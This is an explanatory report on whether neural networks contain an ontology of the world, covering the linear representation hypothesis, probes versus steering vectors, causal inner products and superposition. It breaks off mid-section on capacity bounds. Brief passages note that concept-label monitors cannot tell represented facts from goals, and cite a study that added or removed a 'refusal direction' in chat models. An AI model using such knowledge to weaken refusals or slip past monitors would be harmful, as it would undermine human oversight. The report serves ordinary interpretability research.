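# Do neural networks contain an ontology of the world? The linear representation hypothesis and its evidence

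## The question and the vocabulary it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Inside the network, each word of the input becomes a long list of numbers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that weighted sums of those numbers roughly recover the locations of the world's cities. This result has several possible explanations. The network may contain something like a map. It may instead contain a separate label for each country, in which case the map came from the weighted sums, which the researchers fitted using the true coordinates. Or the words that surround a city's name in ordinary text may reveal its region, so that any compact record of word use would work nearly as well.

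The linear representation hypothesis generalizes from findings of this kind. It holds that neural networks represent the features of their input as directions in a high-dimensional space. A feature is any property that a network may represent, such as a text being about dogs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The formal versions of the hypothesis are not equivalent, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family". All of them concern the form in which networks store features. One could accept the hypothesis and still deny that the stored features add up to an ontology, a structured inventory of the things in a domain and how they relate.

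### From words to vectors and back

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them in weighted sums, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The list that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. The numbers in an activation are coordinates in a space with one dimension per number, so the activation is a vector with a length and a direction.

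Most present language models are transformers, whose parts Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) lay out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it has a learned vector, the token's embedding, and this vector is the same wherever the token occurs: "bank" starts out identical beside a river and beside a loan. The layers then revise it. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, a rule that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as an equation. In words:

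new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and lets later layers use what earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

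We speak of directions in the residual stream, rather than individual coordinates such as the 17th number in the list, because the coordinates have no special standing there. Elhage and colleagues point out that, if we ignore a rescaling step called layer normalization, we could rotate the entire residual stream, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. A meaningful direction may therefore run at any angle to the coordinates. Inside the feed-forward block, however, a non-linear function acts on each number separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes single numbers, the neurons, more likely to mean something on their own.

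A set of directions spans a subspace, which is a flat region through the origin, such as a line for one direction or a plane for two. The residual stream can carry many pieces of information at once in different subspaces. An attention block consists of parallel units called heads. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other. A head's output stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it by adding the negative of that output.

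At the end, the model must turn a vector back into a word. For this, every token has a second learned vector, its unembedding vector. The model takes the dot product of the last residual stream vector with each unembedding vector, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is that token's score, or logit, and a final function converts all the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce the statistics of adjacent pairs, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Even this model's vectors therefore contain information about the world, to the extent that pairs of words carry it.

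### How a dot product reads a direction

Take a network so small that its activation has three numbers, and suppose that it represents two features, the presence of a cat and happiness. Let each unit of cat add (1, 0, 0) to the activation and each unit of happiness add (1, 1, 0). A text with two units of cat and three of happiness then contributes

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (1, 1, 0) = (5, 3, 0).

If something unrelated puts a 4 in the third place, the activation is (5, 3, 4).

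The dot product of (5, 3, 4) with (1, −1, 0) gives the correct amount of cat, 5 × 1 + 3 × (−1) + 4 × 0 = 2. Using cat's own vector, (1, 0, 0), gives 5, which is too high because happiness also adds to the first number. For happiness, (0, 1, 0) gives the correct amount, 3. The vector that represents a feature can therefore differ from the vector used to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the source of the cat and happiness features, calls the first a representation vector and the second a probe vector. The two are the same if the representation vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other.

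In the same example, we can steer the network by adding one more (1, 0, 0) to the activation, which becomes (6, 3, 4). The reading for cat rises to 3, and the reading for happiness does not change. Steering is one kind of intervention, in which researchers change an activation while the network runs and observe how the output responds.

In a real network nobody knows the right vectors beforehand, so researchers fit a linear probe: they collect activations for many inputs whose properties they know, and find the weights that best predict the property from the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark's weighted sums were linear probes, with 8,192 weights for each predicted quantity in the largest model. A probe with that many weights can memorize a good deal, so researchers score probes on inputs not used to fit them.

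The word "feature" can be confusing because some writers use it for a direction inside the network and others for the property outside the network that the direction represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal item that carries information, and its content, the thing represented. In this report, a feature is always a content, and a direction or subspace is a candidate vehicle.

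### What an ontology is, and what a list of labels lacks

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what there is. A network's ontology is something more modest, the inventory of objects, kinds, properties and relations into which the network divides its domain, along with the facts that combine them. A small ontology of French geography might have Lyon and the Rhône as objects, city and river as kinds, "populous" as a property and "lies on" as a relation. It would also need a way to combine these into the fact that Lyon lies on the Rhône. Other definitions are similar. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes ontological structure as the way people organize their knowledge of things by the similarities and differences among their properties. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability research company Goodfire, defines a model's ontology as how it "carves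 up and represents the world conceptually".

Such an inventory may be mistaken, as was the ontology of a chemist who believed in phlogiston. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) asks whether learned representations are discoveries of genuine patterns or merely useful constructions. Scientific realists and anti-realists will answer differently, but they could still agree on which inventory a given network has.

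Facts are the easiest part of an ontology to leave out. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers separates concepts, such as cat or election, from propositions, which combine concepts into something true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, the system could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. The plain form of the linear representation hypothesis leaves the same ambiguity. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes it as the claim that an activation is a sum of concept vectors. A sum does not depend on order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would have the same representation unless something else marks who did the chasing. Facts need not have the form of sentences, however. Chalmers also counts map-like representations,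 since a map depicts things as being a certain way and can be wrong.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A neural network would have active attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. An inventory is standing, so evidence for it has to come from activations over many inputs rather than from any single one.

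An ontology has to include the relations among things, in a form the rest of the computation can use, as well as labels that correlate with the world. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the possibility that their own result reflects only such labels. Suppose the network has one direction for "is in France", another for "is in Spain", another for "is in Japan", and so on, all at right angles to each other. A probe could then assign every place to the middle of its country, and the output would look like a map, even though nothing in the network would put France nearer to Spain than to Japan. The labels would be accurate, but the relations among them would exist only in the probe.

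### The argument in five premises

The case for saying that a network has an ontology of some domain runs as follows.

1. Concepts of objects, properties and relations correspond to identifiable structure in the network's activations.
2. The network built that structure. It was not already in the word statistics, and the probe did not supply it.
3. The network's computation uses the structure.
4. The structure covers the state of the domain and guides prediction in new situations.
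5. There is a fact about which concepts the network has.

Therefore, the network's representations amount to an ontology of the domain.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses how to test the claim that a network has an internal state that stands for the state of the world. Its example of an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner helps distinguish the premises. A camera films a living room, and a network turns the image into motor commands. The network's intermediate activations may contain the robot's position on a floor plan. If a simple function of the activations gives the position, then premise 1 holds for that one property.

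But if an equally simple function could extract the position from the raw camera image, we learn nothing about what the network has done by finding the position inside it. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no such function exists. They call it "emergent" only if the task does not force the network to contain it, as the task of announcing the robot's position would. With language models, the worry is mostly about the input. Li and colleagues note that counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of matters from geography to social structure.

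A network can encode something without using it. One part of the activation could encode the robot's position on the floor plan while the motor commands depended entirely on another part. To test this, we could change the encoded position mid-run and see whether the robot turned as though it were somewhere else. Lee and colleagues complain that work on the linear representation hypothesis often conflates forming a representation with using it, although a linear probe is evidence only that the representation has formed.

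Premise 4 concerns scope. A robot whose network registered its position only along routes from its training would have much less than a model of the room. Good performance is not sufficient evidence of a model either. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition is deliberately minimal and does not require a network to simulate the results of actions, so premise 4 is stricter than their definition. They also speculate that general-purpose systems will have at most local world models, which work for only some kinds of input. If so, the conclusion may hold for a network in some domains but not others.

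The last premise differs from the others because more data of the same sort might not settle it. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition into parts. They give the example of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Depending on the experimenter's choices, it yields fewer, coarser features or more numerous, finer ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues answer that different decompositions may suit different explanatory purposes, much as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. This comparison is compatible with the conclusion, because cells fit inside organs and an ontology can have levels too. Two decompositions would damage the argument if they explained the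 network's behavior equally well but their parts overlapped without fitting inside one another.

### Who accepts the conclusion, and what depends on it

Goodfire comes close to accepting that neural networks contain an ontology of the world. Its essay describes networks as full of internal structure that reflects the outside world. Goodfire expects this because training data come from a structured reality, and a network with a limited number of parameters has to capture the regularities efficiently. For example, neighboring months appear in similar contexts, so a language model learns to arrange the months in a cycle. But Goodfire doubts the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which single straight directions are enough to describe what networks contain. Gurnee and Tegmark are more cautious about the ontology. They regard representations of space and time as ingredients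 of a world model, and conjecture, but do not claim to have shown, that a fuller causal model lies behind them.

Others think that networks superficially mimic their training data. The psychologist Elan Barenholtz (2026) presents a careful form of this doubt. *World Properties without World Models* shows that much of what can be decoded from language models can also be decoded from fixed word vectors, which are computed once from a corpus and ignore context. Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone cannot establish that language models have world models, but does not claim that they lack them. This objection challenges premise 2 and also weakens Goodfire's reason for optimism. If months form a cycle because neighboring months appear near similar words in text, then the cycle is also a property of the text, and a table of word statistics would show it without any network.

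The dispute matters in practice for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what AI systems do in terms of their internal mechanisms. Goodfire compares studying a network's algorithms without its representations to working out how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are. Chalmers argues that safety requires knowing a system's goals and its model of the world, and that knowing which concepts are active is not enough to tell the two apart. For example, a system that represents a war as having broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, but a monitor that reported only the concept labels would raise the same alarm for both.

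Whether the linear representation hypothesis holds also matters for the tools that rely on it. Lee and colleagues find that a substantial share of the papers that invoke the hypothesis assume it without testing it, to justify linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering. Where the assumption fails for a particular model, layer and feature, the measurements are still valid observations, but a non-linear method might have found something that the linear one missed.

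## What it means to say that a concept is represented linearly

The argument that neural networks contain an ontology begins with the premise that concepts correspond to identifiable structure in a network's activations. Calling that structure linear can mean several things. Researchers who report a linear representation of gender, for instance, may mean that "king" and "queen" differ by the same vector as "man" and "woman". They may mean that a linear probe can predict whether a text is about a man or a woman, or that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, one of which stands for gender. In a fourth sense, a concept may occupy a subspace of several dimensions. A concept can be linear in one of these senses without being linear in another.

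### Constant differences between words

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) examined the word vectors that a language model learned from 320 million words of broadcast news. Subtracting the vector for "apples" from the vector for "apple" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "cars" from "car". Some relations of meaning behaved the same way. For example, king − man + woman was very close to queen.

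This regularity lets us answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" We compute b − a + c from the words' vectors and choose the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. With vectors of 1,600 dimensions, this method answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly, whereas guessing would have answered a small fraction of one percent. But the difference between vectors was not constant enough to give the right word for the other 60%.

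Later word vectors did much better on the usual test. Lee and colleagues cite a reported accuracy of 75% for GloVe, a method that computes static embeddings from counts of which words occur near which. But that test had only 15 relations, and more than half of its questions about meaning concerned capital cities. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader test called BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided evenly among inflection, word formation, dictionary relations such as synonymy, and encyclopedic facts. Gladkova and colleagues also trained their own GloVe vectors. The same vectors scored 80.4% on the old test and 28.5% on BATS, so the choice of questions accounts for the gap.

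Accuracy varied widely between relations. Gladkova and colleagues give detailed figures for a second set of vectors, also built from word counts, which did well and badly on the same relations as GloVe. Its accuracy was 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but only 25% on male and female pairs such as king and queen, 10% on animals and their kinds (cat, feline), and 3% on wholes and their parts (car, engine). The last two results are a problem for the idea that word differences contain an ontology, since most ontologies are built around kinds and parts.

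The standard scoring rule also favors the method, because it bars a, b and c from being the answer. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explains that without this rule the nearest word is usually one of the three, most often the word to which the difference was added, so king − man + woman would tend to give back "king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that the score depends both on how consistent the differences are and on which words happen to be neighbors. If "cars" is the closest word to "car", almost any small step away from "car" will find "cars" once "car" is excluded. *Analogies minus analogy test* concludes that the differences are too dissimilar to support this kind of arithmetic. It also concludes that the test measures the regularities badly, not that they are absent.

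### Weighted sums and the probes that read them

The claim about weighted sums concerns whole activations. In the version that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses, an activation h in a language model has the form

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ.

Here b is a fixed vector, each v is a direction of length one, nearly at right angles to the others, and each α is the amount of the corresponding feature in the input. To measure a feature, we take the dot product of h − b with v. To set the feature to a chosen value, we multiply v by the chosen value minus the measured one and add the result to h.

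Both formulas use the same v, which is safe only if the concept vectors are at right angles. The cat and happiness vectors from the earlier example are not. Without the unused third coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. When we used the cat vector to measure the activation (5, 3), we got 5 units of cat, although the activation contained only 2. If we try to remove the cat by subtracting 5 × (1, 0), we are left with (0, 3), which is three units of happiness and minus three units of cat.

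The example's separate probe vectors avoid this error. The table gives the dot product of each probe with each feature vector.

| | cat, (1, 0) | happiness, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| cat probe, (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| happiness probe, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Each probe reads its own feature perfectly because it is at right angles to the other feature's vector. The two feature vectors don't have to be at right angles to each other, and here they overlap.

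*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* splits the hypothesis in two. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that a dot product recovers each weight, to within a small error. Neither guarantees the other. For example, three feature vectors could lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with only one feature present at a time. The activation is then a weighted sum, and we can identify the feature by checking which vector the activation lies along. But a perfect linear probe for the first feature would have to be at right angles to both of the other vectors, and the only such vector in the plane is zero. Accessibility therefore takes more dimensions than representation alone. A feature can also be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. If a feature of strength z produces the activation (z, z²), the probe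 (1, 0) reads z exactly, although the activation is not z times any fixed vector. Adding (1, 0) to steer the network would push the activation off the curve that contains all its normal values.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that, even when both claims hold, a feature's representation vector can be almost at right angles to its own probe vector, while the representation vectors of different features all point in almost the same direction. The construction starts with nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, one for each feature, which serves as both its representation vector and its probe. It then takes two more such vectors and adds three times the first to every representation vector and three times the second to every probe. The additions hardly affect any reading, because they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors. But they do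 change the cosines, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine between a feature's two vectors is now about 0.1, and the cosine between the representation vectors of two unrelated features is about 0.9. The arrangement needs long vectors, because if all of them have lengths close to one and the readings are accurate, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide.

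On this account, a feature in a sparse autoencoder also has two directions, one for reading it from an activation and one for writing it back. Researchers have wondered which of the autoencoder's two sets of weights gives the feature's true direction, but each set gives one of the two.

### Why a steering vector is not a probe

A steering vector and a probe vector are lists of the same length, so it is easy to use one in place of the other. If we steer with the cat probe by adding (1, −1) to an activation, the cat reading goes up by 2 and the happiness reading goes down by 1.

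The two kinds of vector also respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose we replace every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjust the surrounding weights so that the network's output stays the same. A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so it becomes Av. To keep giving the same readings, a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. This is the only vector whose dot product with Ah equals w's dot product with h for every h. Similarly, switching from meters to centimeters multiplies the numerical value of a distance by 100 but divides that of a temperature gradient, in degrees per unit of distance, by 100.

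Let A have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). A leaves the cat vector at (1, 0) and moves the happiness vector from (1, 1) to (0, 1). A⁻ᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). It moves the cat probe from (1, −1) to (1, 0) and leaves the happiness probe at (0, 1). In the new coordinates, the two feature vectors are orthogonal, and each equals its probe. If we had mistakenly transformed the cat probe with A, as if it were a steering vector, it would have become (2, −1), and its output would be twice the amount of cat minus the amount of happiness.

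For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ and A are the same matrix, so the difference disappears. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that under invertible matrices in general, there is no consistent way to convert probes into steering vectors without a rule for measuring lengths and angles. It finds that a well-known study of how chat models refuse requests relies on such a rule without stating it. The researchers in that study computed one vector for refusal and added it to activations, where its length matters. They also removed the part of each activation that lay along the vector, where only its line matters. Both interventions worked, and the researchers counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

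A change of coordinates turns lines into lines and planes into planes, so the fourth claim, about subspaces of several dimensions, still holds after one. Some concepts need more than one dimension. A place has a latitude and a longitude, and some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires a plane. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* also allows one human concept to correspond to several of the directions in its sum. But the more dimensions the subspace has, the weaker the claim becomes. If the subspace is the entire activation space, the claim is only that the concept is represented somewhere in the activations.

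### Three definitions and the inner product that joins them

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked how the different notions relate. They compare three definitions:

- Subspace: all pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ along one common direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe gives the probability that the concept has a certain value.
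- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

Their "subspace" is a line, so the first definition is a version of the displacement claim. Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can change on its own, and they consider only concepts with two values. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be in French and Russian at once.

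The first link between the definitions takes one line of algebra. Let c be the last residual stream vector, which represents the context, and u a word's unembedding vector. The probability of the word is proportional to exp(c · u). Therefore

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = c · (u(queen) − u(king)).

If the subspace definition holds, u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man) are both positive multiples of the same fixed vector g. The dot product c · g gives the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. So g is a linear probe that requires no fitting. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts were mostly about men, a fitted gender probe could learn to respond partly to French, whereas g would not.

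The intervention definition requires a steering vector s. Adding s to c changes the log-odds for gender by a multiple of s · g, and the log-odds for French over English by a multiple of s · f, where f is the probe for French. We want s · g to be positive. We want s · f to be zero, and the same goes for every other concept that is causally separable from gender. The cat and happiness vectors met this condition.

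To get from g to s, Park and colleagues use a different inner product. An inner product is a rule that assigns a number to any two vectors, which determines lengths and angles. The dot product is the most familiar example, but training gives no reason to prefer it, since multiplying all the unembedding vectors by A and all the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ changes the angles but leaves every prediction the same. A *causal inner product* is one under which the probe vectors of causally separable concepts are at right angles. We can write the causal inner product of x and y as x · My for some matrix M. Then Mg has a dot product of zero with the probe of every concept separable from gender and a positive dot product with g, so it meets the conditions we set for s. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, no other direction meets them.

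In the toy example, M has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). It maps the cat probe (1, −1) to the cat feature vector (1, 0), and the happiness probe (0, 1) to the happiness feature vector (1, 1). The inner product of the two probes is (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0, as the definition requires.

In a real model we do not know the probes for thousands of concepts, so we cannot find M this way. Park and colleagues assume that a random vocabulary word's value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, barely helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows M down to a family of matrices. They have no principled way to choose among these, so they use a convenient one, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure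 that first whitens the space, stretching and squeezing it until the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in all directions, and then uses the ordinary dot product.

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, using 27 concepts: 22 relations from BATS, four pairs of languages, and the difference between common and rare words. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the remaining pair lined up with it. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, which had also done badly in Gladkova and colleagues' tests of static embeddings.

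The direction from French to Spanish, computed entirely from output words, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. The gender vector could also steer the model's output. Given "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As Park and colleagues added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. Across a set of such prompts, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king", so it altered gender but not capitalization.

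### Objections to the unification

Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of concept directions were nearly at right angles under their inner product, and took this as a sign that the inner product respects meaning. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of this model, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues add that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability.

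The near-right angles are weak evidence for the causal inner product, even though the exceptions could be meaningful. Verb forms had noticeable inner products with other verb forms, and languages with other languages, but some of that would also happen by chance. The direction from a verb's base form to its "-ing" form and the direction from the base form to the past tense are both calculated by subtracting base forms. If the word lists overlap, the two directions share a component whatever the geometry of the model. This objection does not affect the alignment of word pairs, which Park and colleagues compared with random pairs, or the steering results, which depend on what the model does.

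Other limits come from the definitions. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept like truthfulness has no word pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. Park and colleagues use "bad" and "terrible" as an example of a common and a rare word, but "terrible" is also the stronger word.

The proofs also apply only to the last layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, but Lee and colleagues find that linear structure in experiments is usually clearest in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues also derive a result for other layers, which is that adding αv to an activation raises its dot product with v by α times the squared length of v. But this is true of any vector v, including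 a random one, so it cannot show that the rest of the network responds to the change.

In the middle layers, only experiments can show whether a concept that meets one definition also meets the others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 behaviors and traits of a chat model, using vectors computed from the differences between activations for contrasting examples. The vectors worked more reliably for behaviors whose differences pointed in similar directions, so the intervention definition tended to hold where the displacement claim was closer to true. Braun also compared seven types of prompt for producing the examples. For the same behavior, different prompt types gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Any vector with a positive dot product with the right probe will push the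 output the right way, so successful steering is poor evidence that we have found *the* direction of a concept.

### All features, some features, one feature

Lee and colleagues adopt Lewis Smith's distinction between a strong and a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong form, all the features that a network uses correspond to linear directions, while in the weak form some of them do. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and Lee and colleagues accept several, including the circular representation of weekdays.

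Most papers that cite the hypothesis rely on the weak form, which claims only that some features are linear. This is much harder to refute, because a nonlinear feature does not contradict it. A refutation would have to show that no feature in any network is linear, and the results for gender and plurals already rule that out. But the weak form also gives almost no basis for predicting whether the next feature we study, or features in the next model, will be linear. Lee and colleagues contrast the situation with physics, where the universe does not change overnight while researchers collect evidence. Language models go out of date, and their successors have new activation spaces.

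Lee and colleagues therefore propose a hypothesis about one feature at a time. It fixes a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution of inputs, together with a measure of error and a tolerance ε. It then makes two separate claims:

- Formation: some matrix W and vector b exist such that W × activation + b predicts the feature, with an average error of at most ε over the inputs.
- Use: a specified intervention on this representation produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

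Either claim can turn out false. The formation claim also explains how the same GloVe vectors could look linear on one analogy test and not on another, because the tests used different features and data.

Whether a feature counts as linearly represented depends on the inputs, the tolerance for error, and how the feature is specified. The inputs must be a distribution rather than a fixed list of examples, because with more dimensions than examples a linear function can usually fit any labels. The researcher chooses the tolerance, and a generous one lets almost any feature qualify. How the feature is specified can even determine whether a standard counterexample is one. If the seven weekdays lie evenly spaced on a circle, no single direction puts them in their cyclical order. But seven linear scores, one for each day, can identify every day correctly, because each day lies farther out in its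 own direction than the other six. Under the new definition, "which day is it?" would be linearly represented.

This permissiveness limits how well the definition can support the argument about ontology. A network with only the separate country labels described earlier would pass both parts of the test for every country, as long as its output depended on those labels in the right way. The distance between countries would be a further feature, to be tested with its own error measure and intervention.

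## How more concepts than neurons can fit in one layer

If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could represent at most 4,096 concepts. An ontology of any large part of the world needs far more. A language model's vocabulary alone has tens of thousands of tokens, and there are also people, places, species and the properties of whole sentences. If right angles were required, the claim that concepts correspond to directions would fail for most concepts, even if linear probes worked well on the few that researchers test.

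A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if their directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Superposition means using these overlapping directions to store more features than the layer has dimensions. This causes interference, in which the reading for one feature includes some of another, as when we measured cat with the cat vector and picked up happiness too.

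*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern form of the idea to studies of embeddings. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one of these studies in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In it, Arora and others proved, under a simplified model of how text is generated, that the static embedding of a word with several senses is roughly a sum of one vector per sense, weighted by how common each sense is. The embedding of "bank" would combine a vector for its river sense with one for its money sense.

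### A small network that learns to share dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to inspect every feature's direction. The input is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each number by a learned direction for that feature and adds the results to get an activation, which has fewer numbers than the input. It is trained to rebuild the input from this activation. For each feature, it takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, adds a learned constant (the bias), and replaces negative results with zero (a ReLU). Training reduces the squared error, with more weight on more important features. The researchers chose the features, so the experiment concerns how a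 network stores concepts, not which concepts it would find.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the rectifier did not store more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

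Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. Without the rectifier, any overlap between two directions, positive or negative, adds to the error. With the rectifier, a negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active, because the unwanted reading is set to zero. A negative bias can let the rectifier remove the unwanted readings from small positive overlaps too.

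### Three features in a plane

We can check this by hand with the earlier example of three feature vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. If each has length one, the dot product of any two is −0.5. The table shows the values the network reads out when different features are active at strength 1, with no bias.

| Active features | Dot products | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
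| first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readings are exact. When two are active, the network identifies the right features but reads each at half its true strength. If the second feature were half as strong as the first, its reading would be zero and the network would miss it. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

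How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is active independently half of the time, 57% of the inputs that contain any feature contain two or three. If each is active 1% of the time, the figure falls to 1%. A network that dropped the third feature would be wrong every time that feature appeared. Sharing the plane is therefore a poor choice when features are common but a very good one when they are rare. Most concepts are rare, since most passages of text have nothing to do with them.

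A linear probe can score poorly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly, because the probe lacks a rectifier. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. However rare the features are, the best linear probe accounts for only half of the variance in each. With a rectifier, the proportion approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

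### What the arrangements depend on

In larger versions of the experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. The fractions clustered at values that correspond to simple shapes: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Different shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered only with the few others in its shape. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of their toy model. Shi and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting that a related model with a different training objective tends to put its features into one large block instead.

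The features in that experiment were also independent of one another, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Interference could help here because some words, such as "December" and "Christmas", often occur together. If their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas" when "Christmas" is likely to be present too. With only 200 dimensions, the network's word directions clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalized large weights.

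This difference matters for the ontology argument. If features are independent and equally important, the grouping of features into triangles is arbitrary, and the angle between two concepts doesn't indicate how they are related. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained, the angles do reflect relations, but these are relations between words that appear together, so they don't help show that the network learned more than word statistics.

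### How many features fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, which separated linear representation from linear accessibility, also puts bounds on the capacity of a layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng state them in terms of four quantities:

- d is the number of dimensions.
- m is the number of features that the layer can represent.
- k is the largest number of features active on any one input.
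- ε is the error allowed in reading a feature, whose strength lies between −1 and 1.

If the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, how large must its dimension d be for every feature to be readable whenever at most k features are active?

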